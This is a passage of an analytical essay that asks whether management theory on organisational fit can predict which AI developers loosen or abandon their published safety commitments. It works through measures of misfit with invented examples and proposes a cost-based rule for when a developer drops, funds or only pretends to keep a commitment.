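# Can organisational fit theory predict which AI developers keep their safety commitments?

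## What AI developers promise, and how a promise erodes

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on what it will do if a model poses a catastrophic risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers that have published one in *Silent Revision*, a study of how these frameworks change. Each framework consists largely of safety commitments, which are published statements that the developer will or will not do something to limit the risks of its models. Developers write the commitments themselves and can rewrite them, and several have loosened theirs.

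Organisational fit theory, which comes from management research, holds that an organisation performs worse and tends to change when its strategy, structure and resources do not suit one another. If that is right, the theory might help predict which developers will keep their safety commitments. No published study appears to have applied it to safety frameworks, so the attempt has to start with what developers promise in those documents and what would count as going back on it.

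### One commitment taken apart

Most frameworks centre on the if-then commitment. If a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model until they are. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, works through the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

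The commitment begins with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Karnofsky sets it at the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of the early frameworks, including that readers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with such weapons. If two honest readers place a threshold differently, a developer can cross it without anyone being sure it has.

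The developer then tests whether the model has reached the threshold. Ideally, researchers would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but more often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be close, so some developers leave a buffer and act when the threshold looks near. The result also depends on the testers' effort, because a badly prompted model can look harmless.

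The example requires two kinds of safeguard. Users who try hard to extract the advice must reliably fail, and the developer must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. The developer may not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can meet both requirements, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. This restriction is the expensive part of the commitment, and without it the rest would be little more than a plan for testing.

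Some developers have linked these parts more firmly than others. According to the Carnegie Endowment piece, in 2024 OpenAI committed not to deploy models above one risk level or continue developing them above another, while Google DeepMind left safeguards to be chosen case by case.

OpenAI's model Astra shows a commitment of this type in operation. On 7 August 2026 the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in the unreleased model, and was pausing and slowing work on it. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out stronger monitoring and security and tied the pace of development to them. By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold because,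 given the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The same article reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework just as it had begun to constrain Astra's development.

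### Where the frameworks came from, and who may change them

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. The practice became an industry norm on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed to a common set of voluntary commitments. According to the UK government, companies without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

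AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains the same four parts as Karnofsky's example. Signatories promise to set thresholds, assess whether a model has breached them, explain how they will keep risk below them and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot. Two other clauses are relevant to erosion. The companies promise "sufficient resources" for the work but give no figure. They may also change their approach as the science develops, if they tell the public and explain why.

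Each developer therefore controls revisions to its own policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's board of directors approves the policy and consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, about changes. It found that Google DeepMind gives much less detail, referring to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

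Law has since added limited duties. California requires large developers that materially modify their frameworks to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to send each update, with a changelog, to the EU's AI Office within five business days. As Zhu describes them, both rules require developers to disclose and explain revisions, but neither requires official approval before a revision takes effect. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Since revisions need no approval, the possibility of a fine gives a developer that expects to miss a commitment a reason to revise it first.

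### Four kinds of erosion

Here, a safety commitment erodes when the developer weakens it, removes it or fails to carry it out. This can happen with or without a change to the commitment's wording. Suppose a developer's framework contains this sentence: "Before each release, an outside laboratory will spend four weeks testing whether the model helps with biological weapons." The commitment could erode in any of four ways.

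| Kind of erosion | Invented example | Where an outsider might find it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer weakens the text | The next version reads "an outside laboratory may test the model where practical" | A comparison of the two versions |
| The developer removes the text | The next version has no sentence on outside testing | The same comparison, plus a search of the developer's other policies |
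| The text stands but the developer does not follow it | The laboratory receives the model four days before release | The laboratory, staff, or the developer's own admission |
| The developer withdraws the people or computing power | A reorganisation cuts the team that prepares models for the laboratory from ten people to two | Staff departures, budgets, allocations of computing power |

Weakening is the easiest to document because both versions are usually public. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what consequence follows. The wording of obligations ranges from "must" and "will", through "aim to" and "may", to recommendations, so a small edit can weaken a commitment considerably. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind once wrote that a safety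 case, its structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In the next version, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards with a statement that it may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

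Removal takes more care to establish, since a commitment missing from a revised framework may appear in a companion document. Zhu codes such cases separately, as relocated. Developers' own accounts of their revisions are a poor guide to what was removed. In the revisions for which they gave any account, developers did not fully identify 23 of the 31 removals.

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation keeps a policy on paper but departs from it in practice. Evidence of this among AI developers is thin. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had carried out pledges made to the US government from 2023 onwards. On the pledge to report publicly on their systems, the average score was 64%, with Anthropic at 100% and Apple at 14%. A low score may mean that a company did nothing, or that it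 did the work but published little, and outsiders can't easily tell which. A company might also strengthen its internal process while simplifying the public document, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

Withdrawn resources may be the earliest and least visible sign of trouble. Good testing needs experienced researchers with time to get the best out of a model. In a statement quoted in the Carnegie Endowment piece, Anthropic wrote that its security and testing teams "have had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. If a developer cuts such teams instead, its commitment is in danger well before it misses a test or changes the commitment's wording. The invented laboratory commitment above would still look intact after the reorganisation, until the next release.

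### When a revision is a correction

Loosening a commitment does not always make it worse. Developers wrote the first frameworks when they had little experience of testing for catastrophic abilities, so some of the rules were bound to be mistaken. Karnofsky presented if-then commitments partly as a way to find out which tests and safeguards are practical, and on that view a framework that never changed would be a bad sign.

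A small case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer is improving a commitment or weakening it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out. It wrote that the delay had let its teams do better work, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The old rule may have been producing worse tests, but Anthropic also missed a deadline and responded by doubling the time allowed. The disclosure counts in its favour, since outsiders would have struggled to discover a three-day lapse. However, the company was judging itself, and its remedy lightened its duties. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. That case is clearer, because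 Anthropic undertook to track the gaps and left the standard unchanged.

Timing helps to settle such cases. A fault is more credible if the developer identified it while the rule was still easy to follow than if it discovered it as a model neared the threshold. Stelling and colleagues likewise think the ambiguity matters most when a change comes close to a high-stakes release. But timing cannot decide the matter alone, because a developer also learns most about a rule when the rule first constrains it. OpenAI's rewriting of its framework in August 2026 is therefore open to both readings.

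The replacement rule is better evidence. If the developer can show that it serves the old purpose at least as well, for example with results from evaluations run at both the old and new intervals, and outside experts agree, the change looks like a correction. Across the whole revision, a developer honestly correcting its errors should find rules that were too lax as well as rules that were too strict, unless there is reason to think the first drafts were mostly too strict.

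Zhu found that developers' accounts did not fully identify 70% of weakened, removed or relocated commitments, against 52% of strengthened ones. We would expect this gap under decoupling, but Zhu declines to infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may simply be most enthusiastic about the new instruments they have built.

This limits what a count of changes can prove. The weakening share of a revision is the fraction of materially changed existing commitments that were weakened, removed or moved to another document. It measures the direction of changes but not whether they were justified, so it overstates erosion when the old rule was a bad one. It also misses commitments that the developer left in print but stopped keeping.

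### What a prediction would have to get right

Fit theory uses three terms. Strategy is what an organisation is trying to achieve and how. An AI developer might, for example, aim to release the most capable model on the market every few months. Structure is how the organisation divides work and authority, such as whether a developer's safety testers report to the head of product or to someone who can stop a release. Resourcing is the money, staff, computing power and time it gives a task, compared with what the task needs. For example, a developer might allow two people and one week for tests that require ten people and four weeks.

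Fit is the degree to which these suit one another and the organisation's environment. Misfit is a measured departure from fit, though how to measure it is a separate problem. A developer with the strategy and resourcing just described and a commitment to four weeks of testing has a misfit. It can remove the misfit by hiring eight people, releasing models less often, or loosening the commitment. Only loosening the commitment is erosion, so a theory could predict that the developer will change without predicting that it will break its promise.

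Whether misfit predicts erosion is therefore a question in three parts:

- **Which developers?** Those with greater misfit should erode more of their commitments than those with less, and the ranking should hold up against simpler guesses, such as that everyone loosens under competition.
- **Which commitments?** Developers rarely loosen everything at once. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause in the same revision in which it added new commitments. The theory ought to pick out the ones that obstruct the strategy or need resources the developer has not provided.
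- **When?** The misfit has to come first. It is easy to find misfit in a company that has just loosened its rules, so the score must rest on evidence from before the revision.

Withdrawn staff or computing power can count as both misfit and erosion. If a developer disbands a testing team and that event is counted in both the fit score and the outcome, the prediction comes true by definition. A fair test would use the loss of the team only to predict something later, such as a missed evaluation or weaker wording in the next version of the framework.

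## How organisational fit is defined and measured

Testing whether misfit comes before the erosion of safety commitments requires a definition of fit precise enough to score each organisation. Management researchers have proposed several definitions, and two of them can rank the same pair of organisations in opposite orders.

### No structure is best everywhere

Classical management writers looked for principles of good organisation that would hold in any company. Contingency theory, which developed in reaction to them, is the view that no structure is best everywhere. According to *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory* (Van de Ven and Drazin, 1984), the theory's many versions share the proposition that an outcome such as high performance results from a match between two or more factors. These are usually an organisation's structure and its circumstances, such as its size, its technology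 and the uncertainty of its work. For example, an office that processes near-identical insurance claims can run on written procedures and close supervision, and would do badly with a research laboratory's structure. The laboratory would do badly with the office's structure because nobody can write a procedure for a problem that has not come up yet.

In 1978 Raymond Miles and Charles Snow applied this reasoning to strategy. They argued that a company has to find consistent answers to three questions: which products and markets to pursue, how to make and deliver the products, and how to run the organisation. They described four types of company. A defender keeps to a narrow market it knows and tries to serve it more efficiently than anyone else. A prospector keeps looking for new products and markets. An analyser runs a stable core business and enters new markets once others have shown that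 they work. A reactor has no consistent strategy and changes when events force it to.

*Managing organizational stretch to overcome the uncertainty of the Great Recession* (Gurkov and Settles, 2011) lists the structure and leadership style that researchers usually pair with each type. The table below simplifies that list and adds a column on resources, inferred from the four strategies.

| Type | Structure | Leadership and readiness to change | Resources the strategy calls for |
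|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Many written rules, decisions made at the top | Managers involve themselves in detail and avoid risk; low readiness | Efficient equipment and specialists in one line of work |
| Prospector | Few written rules, decisions delegated | Managers leave detail to others and accept risk; high readiness | Researchers, and money for projects that may fail |
| Analyser | Many written rules, decisions delegated | Managers leave detail to others and avoid risk; high readiness | An efficient core business and a separate development group |
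| Reactor | Few written rules, decisions made at the top | Managers involve themselves in detail and accept risk; low readiness | No settled need, because the strategy keeps changing |

Only the other three types can serve as ideals. The reactor's row describes a common condition, and a company could match it exactly and still be badly organised.

The types suggest that safety commitments might be a poor fit for an AI developer. A company that releases a new model every few months looks like a prospector. A safety framework requires written rules, fixed tests and senior leaders who decide whether to release, all of which are characteristic of a defender.

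### Internal and external fit

Lin, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of external fit and internal fit*, use "external fit" for the match between strategy and environment, and "internal fit" for the match between strategy and the organisation's structure and resources. A company can have either without the other. A typewriter manufacturer in 1995, for example, might have had internal fit, with the right factories, staff and managers for making typewriters, but lacked external fit because computers were replacing typewriters.

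Lin and colleagues argue that good internal fit can later harm external fit. When a company's choices depend closely on one another, it is hard to change just one. Managers who have succeeded with one view of the market may miss signs that the market has changed. And a company that already uses its resources well sees little reason to move them.

A single score for fit would hide the difference between internal and external fit, which matters for safety commitments. Suppose a developer has promised four weeks of testing before each release and has hired enough testers, who report to someone with the power to stop a release. Its internal fit is good. But if its rivals test for one week and customers go to whoever releases first, its external fit is poor, and hiring more testers would not improve it.

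### Six meanings of fit

Researchers who agree on which factors should match can still define "match" mathematically in several ways. In *The Concept of Fit in Strategy Research*, Venkatraman (1986) distinguished six forms of fit and complained that researchers often argued for one and tested another. This working paper became a standard journal article in 1989.

When fit is defined as mediation, strategy affects performance indirectly, for example by changing the organisation's structure. Gestalts are combinations of features that recur together, which researchers find by sorting organisations into clusters. In covariation, several features rise and fall together because they reflect one underlying consistency, much as scores on different mental tests may reflect general intelligence.

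The other three are easier to turn into a score. Let X be a score for an organisation's strategy, Z a score for its structure and Y its performance.

**Moderation** means that the effect of strategy on performance depends on structure. Researchers estimate an equation from data on many organisations:

Y = a₀ + a₁X + a₂Z + a₃XZ + error

If a₃ is positive, an extra point of X adds more to performance in organisations with a higher Z. If a₃ is indistinguishable from zero, there is no evidence of this form of fit. Venkatraman points out that the method cannot separate the existence of fit from its effect on performance. It can show that fit matters across a group, but not how well any one organisation fits.

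**Matching** means that two scores should be close. Misfit is the gap between them, with both on the same scale:

M = |X − Z|

A researcher can calculate M without knowing an organisation's performance, and so can measure misfit before looking for its effects. Venkatraman's example of matching is the historian Alfred Chandler's thesis that a company with several different businesses needs a separate division for each, while one that expands geographically needs field offices. The weakness of matching is that the difference between two imperfect measurements is less reliable than the measurements themselves.

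John Naman and Dennis Slevin published a fit score for manufacturing firms in 1993. They theorised that a firm in a turbulent environment should be more entrepreneurial and more loosely structured than one in a calm environment. They compared the turbulence each firm faced with its entrepreneurial style, structure and mission, and took larger gaps to mean worse fit. Because they based the standard for good fit on theory, a firm's results did not affect its score.

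**Profile deviation** extends the comparison to any number of features. The researcher sets an ideal score for each feature and measures how far the organisation is from the whole set:

D = √ Σ w(x − ideal)²

D is the square root of a weighted sum over all the features. Each feature contributes the squared difference between the organisation's score x and the ideal, multiplied by a weight w for the feature's importance. A D of zero means perfect fit. Squaring makes one large departure from the ideal count for more than several small ones of the same total size. Van de Ven and Drazin start with equal weights and introduce unequal ones as a refinement. Venkatraman puts the weight inside the square, so doubling it quadruples the feature's contribution to the sum.

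### A worked example

Two invented software companies, Ash and Birch, operate in a market that changes fast enough to call for a prospector. Each has scores from 0 to 10 for strategy (how much it relies on new products), structure (how much it delegates decisions) and resourcing (how its research staff and money compare with what its plans need).

| | Strategy | Structure | Resourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
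| Ideal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ash | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Birch | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Birch has the better fit under matching, because the gap between its strategy and structure is 0, while Ash's is 3. Birch is well short of the ideal on both strategy and structure, but matching depends only on the gap between them.

Under moderation, strategy times structure is 54 for Ash and 25 for Birch, so if a₃ is positive and the other coefficients are zero, the equation predicts that Ash will perform better. However, the product alone is an unreliable measure of fit because it depends on where the scales start. If we counted both scores from 7 instead of from 0, the products would be −2 for Ash and 4 for Birch. The full equation would still predict that Ash does better, because a₀, a₁ and a₂ would change to offset the shift.

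Profile deviation brings in resourcing, so it needs weights. Suppose resourcing matters twice as much as either of the others, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5:

- Ash: 0.25 × 1² + 0.25 × 2² + 0.5 × 4² = 9.25, so D = 3.04
- Birch: 0.25 × 3² + 0.25 × 3² + 0.5 × 0² = 4.5, so D = 2.12

Birch fits better. Now suppose that strategy and structure each matter twice as much as resourcing, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2:

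- Ash: 0.4 × 1² + 0.4 × 2² + 0.2 × 4² = 5.2, so D = 2.28
- Birch: 0.4 × 3² + 0.4 × 3² + 0.2 × 0² = 7.2, so D = 2.68

Now Ash fits better, although neither company has changed. Whoever chooses the weights can therefore decide which one fits better, at least when two organisations are this close.

The formula also treats a surplus the same as a shortage. If Ash had scored 10 on resourcing, the surplus of 2 would have counted against it as much as a shortage of 2. That makes little sense for a safety commitment, because a developer with more testers than it needs is unlikely to skip its tests. Spare resources are a form of slack, which Van de Ven and Drazin list among the ways an organisation can make its work easier to coordinate. For features such as staff and time, a score that counts only shortfalls would be closer to the theory.

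### What happens with real data

In *An Examination of Alternative Forms of Fit in Contingency Theory*, Drazin and Van de Ven (1984) tested several forms of fit on one set of data. They studied 629 work units in 60 local offices that ran unemployment insurance and job services in California and Wisconsin. They predicted that units with routine work would do best with standard procedures and little discretion for employees, and that units with uncertain work would need more expert staff, fewer set procedures and more discussion. They measured eleven such features, and they measured performance as job satisfaction and output per full-time post.

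Only one of the 22 moderation tests found a significant interaction, which is about what chance would produce. A version of matching, which measured each unit's distance from the average relationship between uncertainty and a given feature, did little better. Four of its 22 correlations were significant, and one of those had the wrong sign. But in the profile deviation analysis, which covered all eleven features, units further from their ideal had lower output (a correlation of −0.25) and lower job satisfaction (−0.14).

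These relationships are weak. Squaring the correlations shows that distance from the ideal accounts for about 6% of the variation in output and 2% of the variation in satisfaction. The results still suggest that features matter in combination. Van de Ven and Drazin explain how tests of single pairs can miss this. If organisations go wrong in many different ways, the units that get any one feature wrong may get several others right, so averaging across units hides the effect of each mistake.

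Other data have favoured other forms of fit. Hoffman, Cullen and colleagues (1992), in *Alternative Methods for Measuring Organization Fit*, compared moderation with matching in 68 newspaper organisations and judged moderation more viable. Venkatraman reports that in simulations, moderation, matching and mediation had a close to zero chance of all giving the same answer. A theory that fails in one form may therefore be right in another. This is a fair defence but a dangerous one, because a researcher who can keep changing the form until one works will never have to give up the theory.

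Parker and van Witteloostuijn (2010), in *A General Framework for Estimating Multidimensional Contingency Fit*, show how to estimate the effects of single pairs of variables and of larger bundles together, which makes researchers less tempted to report only the form of fit that worked. The method needs data on many organisations, but only twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks by Zhu's count. With so few, a researcher has to choose the form of fit in advance, on theoretical grounds. Profile deviation is the natural choice here because the claim being tested is that strategy, structure and resourcing suit one another as a set.

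### Taking the ideal from the winners

Researchers usually find an ideal profile by averaging the scores of the best performers. This risks circular reasoning, because if the ideal is based on successful companies, finding that companies unlike them are less successful shows little. Some early contingency research was even more circular, because researchers assumed that organisations that survive must fit their circumstances and so never measured performance.

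Venkatraman and Prescott (1987), in *Environment — Strategy Coalignment*, took more care than most to avoid the problem. They used data from 1976 to 1979 to sort 1,638 business units into eight kinds of environment. In each environment, they averaged the profiles of the tenth of units with the highest return on investment to get an ideal profile. They then excluded those units from the test, along with the bottom tenth, because removing only the top could have biased the result. They also built a comparison profile from features that had shown no significant link with returns in that environment. Units further from the ideal had lower returns in all eight environments, and in seven of them distance from the ideal predicted returns significantly better than distance from the comparison profile did. Data on 821 units from 1980 to 1983 gave similar results.

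This is good evidence that the winners had something in common, but the test is still partly circular. Venkatraman and Prescott chose the features and their weights by checking which ones went with high returns, before setting the top tenth aside. Their definition of fit was therefore partly based on the same units they used to test it. They repeated these steps for the later period with a new set of winners. A harder test would have used the profile from the 1970s to predict returns in the 1980s.

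The better reply is to take the ideal from theory before looking at anyone's performance. Drazin and Van de Ven came close. They calculated their ideal scores by averaging high performers, but the theory had already predicted whether each feature should be high, medium or low at each level of uncertainty. The high performers' profiles differed significantly on seven of the eleven features, and on those seven they followed the predictions closely. Leaving the high performers out of the test hardly changed the correlations.

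Ideals derived from theory tend to be vague. A theory may imply that staff expertise should be high, but it rarely specifies a score of 8 rather than 7, and Venkatraman and Prescott thought it nearly impossible to set such numbers from theory alone. A safety commitment helps because it sets part of the ideal. If a developer promises four weeks of testing and the work takes ten people, the standard is ten people and four weeks, whether or not any successful developer has met it.

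### When several designs work

Profile deviation usually assumes one ideal for each set of circumstances, but several designs may do equally well. Organisation theorists call this possibility equifinality. According to Van de Ven and Drazin, John Child found that both centralised and decentralised airlines could perform well in similarly uncertain conditions. One explanation is that an organisation with more information to handle can either improve the systems that serve its central decision-makers or let people lower down coordinate directly. If the ideal profile includes only one of these approaches, the formula will count a well-run organisation that uses the other as a misfit. Venkatraman and Prescott acknowledged that they used a single ideal out of practical necessity, since they had too few top performers in each environment to look for more.

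One remedy is to allow several ideals and measure each organisation's distance from the nearest. In the worked example, a second ideal of 5, 5 and 8 would turn Birch from a doubtful case into a perfect one. The danger is that an analyst could add an ideal for every successful company, and then all of them would fit. Child's airlines suggest a limit on which ideals to add, because more than one design may work but a mixture of them may not. The airlines that did well had internally consistent structures, whether centralised or not, while the weaker ones had tried to respond to several conflicting demands at once.

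Van de Ven and Drazin suggest another remedy, which is to score an arrangement by what it achieves and ignore its form. In their example, the score depends on whether an organisation can process as much information as its work requires. For a promise to run safety tests, the score would depend on whether the developer can complete them properly and on time. A developer with an in-house team could then score the same as one that uses an outside laboratory.

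### Seeing misfit after the fact

Every organisation departs from some ideal, so anyone who already knows that a company failed can find a misfit to blame. However, Gurkov and Settles describe "strategic stretch", in which managers create a mismatch on purpose, for instance by changing the structure before the strategy, to push the organisation towards something new. The same gap can therefore be called stretch if the company prospers and misfit if it fails. Unless someone says beforehand which gaps are harmful, the theory is compatible with any outcome. Gurkov and Settles make part of this point when they write that the notion of misfit requires a clear definition of fit.

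Researchers can guard against hindsight by settling the method before they look at the outcomes. They write down which features to score, the ideal to compare them with, how to weight them, what score counts as high misfit, and what result would count against the theory. They then score organisations that kept their course as well as those that changed it, because misfit that is equally common in both groups can't explain why some changed. Where possible, the scorers should not know which organisations changed course.

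It is hard to find people who can score AI developers without knowing the outcome, since anyone who knows the industry well enough to score Anthropic or OpenAI probably also knows that both have revised their safety frameworks. Scorers can restrict themselves to documents that predate a revision, but they can't forget which documents turned out to matter. Future revisions would give the theory a cleaner test, provided that someone publishes the scores before they happen.

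## How misfit can lead an organisation to drop a commitment

A misfit score describes an organisation at one moment. To predict whether a commitment will erode, we also need to know how managers respond to misfit. The standard answer is organisation theorist Lex Donaldson's theory of structural adaptation to regain fit.

### Donaldson's cycle

Donaldson (1987), in *Strategy and Structural Adjustment to Regain Fit and Performance*, argued that organisations change their structure to recover a fit they have lost. Take a company that has one production department, one sales department and one product:

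1. **A contingency changes.** A contingency is a circumstance that the structure has to suit, such as the organisation's size or strategy. Here, the company starts selling three unrelated products.
2. **Misfit arises.** The two departments now have to divide their attention between products that have little in common, and only the chief executive can settle the conflicts.
3. **Performance falls.** Decisions take longer, mistakes multiply and profits drop.
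4. **The organisation changes something.** The company gives each product its own division, with its own production and sales staff.
5. **Fit returns**, and performance recovers.

The organisation makes the change in step 4 because of the mismatch, and the new strategy matters only because it created that mismatch. *Explaining Structural Change in Organisations* (Donaldson, 1984) tested this explanation against the alternative that a new strategy directly causes a new structure, using data on companies' strategies and structures over time. The data supported both hypotheses based on mismatch, but not the direct one. Applied to AI, this means that a developer with more dangerous models would loosen its safety commitments only if it was badly equipped to keep them.

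The original cycle doesn't explain why an organisation with good fit would lose it. In *Towards a concept of dynamic fit in contingency theory*, Klaas sets out Donaldson's later answer, that good fit produces good results, which produce growth, and the organisation outgrows its structure. A developer whose models sell well may release more of them and overload its testers. Misfit can also come from outside, for example through a new technology, or from managers who change the strategy before the structure because a new structure takes time to build.

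A developer that publishes a demanding commitment and then recruits people to meet it will have a large misfit for several months, even though it is doing what we want. Klaas points out that comparing organisations at a single moment cannot distinguish this misfit from the harmful kind. A scorer therefore needs to assess each developer on at least two dates to see whether the gap is closing.

### What the theory leaves open

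For predicting erosion, the weak point is step 4, because a developer can repair a misfit by keeping its promise or by breaking it.

In a 1987 study, Donaldson found that companies whose strategy and structure did not fit usually changed their structure rather than their strategy. A safety commitment is closer to structure, since it consists of rules and procedures, so we should expect few developers to change their strategy by slowing releases for the sake of a testing rule. But a developer could keep its strategy either by dropping the rule or by hiring more testers, and we cannot tell from this finding which it would do.

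Research on how companies respond to poor results has had a similar gap. Kuusela, Keil and Maula (2017), in *Driven by aspirations, but in what direction?*, criticised existing theory for treating a shortfall as a trigger for change of any kind. They followed 530 American technology and communications companies from 1992 to 2014 and set two targets for each company's return on assets, one based on its own past results and the other on those of its five closest peers. Companies just below target tended to buy other businesses, which consumes resources, while companies far below it tended to sell businesses, which frees resources. The telecoms company Qwest, for example, fell well short in 2001 and 2002 with almost no financial slack, and had to sell parts of its directory business.

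Dropping a safety commitment frees the resources spent on it, so a developer under financial pressure may be more likely to drop it. This is only an analogy with a company selling a subsidiary. Such a sale does not usually break a public promise, whereas a developer must also weigh the reaction to breaking one.

### A cheapest-repair rule

The rule below is a proposal to fill the gap. It is new here, and nobody has tested it. It assumes that a developer whose commitment does not suit its strategy or resources has three possible repairs:

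- **Drop or weaken the commitment, at cost k.** This includes public criticism, lost customers and staff who resign.
- **Change the strategy or fund the commitment properly, at cost s.** This includes salaries, computing power and sales lost through later releases.
- **Keep the words but not the practice, at cost d.** This is decoupling, and its main cost is the risk of exposure.

Let L be the loss the developer expects if it leaves the misfit alone. If L is greater than the smallest of k, s and d, the developer makes the repair with that cost. Otherwise it leaves the misfit alone.

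These are all harms to the developer. Harm to the public counts only if the developer expects to suffer for it or its leaders care about it. Leaders who believe that a test prevents deaths will have a higher k than leaders who think it is for show, even if both would face the same criticism for dropping it.

Suppose an invented developer, Cedar, has promised that if its next model reaches a capability threshold for biological weapons, ten specialists will test the safeguards for four weeks before release. Cedar employs two such specialists and has left one week for the tests. If the work divides evenly, two people need 20 weeks, so the release would be 19 weeks late. Each week of delay costs $5 million in sales, for a total of $95 million. Cedar puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 40%, so the expected loss, L, is 0.4 × $95 million = $38 million.

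Dropping the commitment would cost Cedar an estimated $12 million in lost business and resignations, so k is 12. To carry out the commitment, Cedar would hire eight specialists at $1.5 million each, or $12 million in total. The tests would still take three weeks longer than planned, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 3 × 5 = $6 million. That brings the total to $18 million, so s is 18. Cedar could also claim to be ready for the tests without hiring anyone. It would then face a 20% chance of exposure, which would do $100 million in damage, so d is 20.

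Cedar drops the commitment because 12 is the lowest of the three costs and well below 38. But the result is sensitive to the costs, as the table shows. Amounts are in millions of dollars, L is 38 in every row, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Situation | Drop it (k) | Fund it (s) | Keep only the words (d) | What Cedar does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 18 | 20 | Drops the commitment |
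| Cedar promises customers $23 million in refunds if it ever removes the commitment | 35 | 18 | 20 | Hires the specialists |
| Specialists become scarce and cost $3 million each | 35 | 30 | 20 | Keeps the words but not the practice |
| Inspections raise the chance of exposure to 50% | 35 | 30 | 50 | Hires the specialists |

The refund promise raises k above s, and a law that charged Cedar $23 million for removing the commitment would do the same. But raising k is enough only while complying costs Cedar less than pretending to comply. Once a shortage of specialists makes complying more expensive than pretending, the higher k keeps the commitment in writing, but Cedar can save money by only pretending to follow it, until inspections make pretending expensive too.

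If all three repairs cost more than $38 million, Cedar would do nothing. It would then release the model 19 weeks late and keep its promise, provided it stuck to that decision once the delay began. An organisation can therefore keep a commitment despite a large misfit simply because every repair is too expensive.

Real managers don't have these figures, and few would write them down if they did. Klaas notes that Donaldson's later work assumes managers settle for a tolerable fit because they can't identify the best one. The rule only requires ranking the costs, and the ranking is sometimes clear from outside the organisation. But an analyst must estimate it before the developer acts, as with the misfit score. The rule also assumes that somebody makes a choice, so it doesn't cover normalisation of deviance, in which staff gradually stop noticing that they have departed from their organisation's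 rules.

### What the present law does to the costs

California's law on frontier AI affects d more than k. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and creates a channel for employees to report to the authorities. These provisions make it riskier for a developer to keep a commitment on paper without following it in practice.

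The law does much less to discourage a developer from changing the text of a commitment, since it requires only disclosure and a justification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the law does not define the "material modification" that triggers this duty.

Suppose writing and defending the justification adds $1 million to Cedar's k, while employees' reports raise the chance of exposure from 20% to 30%. Even ignoring any fine, k is now 13 and d is 30. Funding the tests still costs 18, so Cedar still drops the commitment. If dropping it had originally cost $25 million, Cedar would have funded the tests with or without the law.

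The maximum fine is $1 million. Amendments had reduced it from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity or a lost government contract could easily cost more.

This balance follows from the law's purpose. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an approach that lets companies design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. If a developer may choose its own rules, the state can more readily punish it for misreporting them than for choosing weaker ones. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks.

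Mandatory standards could give developers less reason to drop a commitment, because a developer cannot remove a requirement set by someone else. California announced its next steps towards such standards in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state required Cedar's four weeks of testing, Cedar would still have to run the tests even if it removed the commitment from its framework.

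### Why a strategy is harder to change than a promise

The example treats hiring eight people as a separate decision, but one change often requires others, which can make s much larger than it looks.

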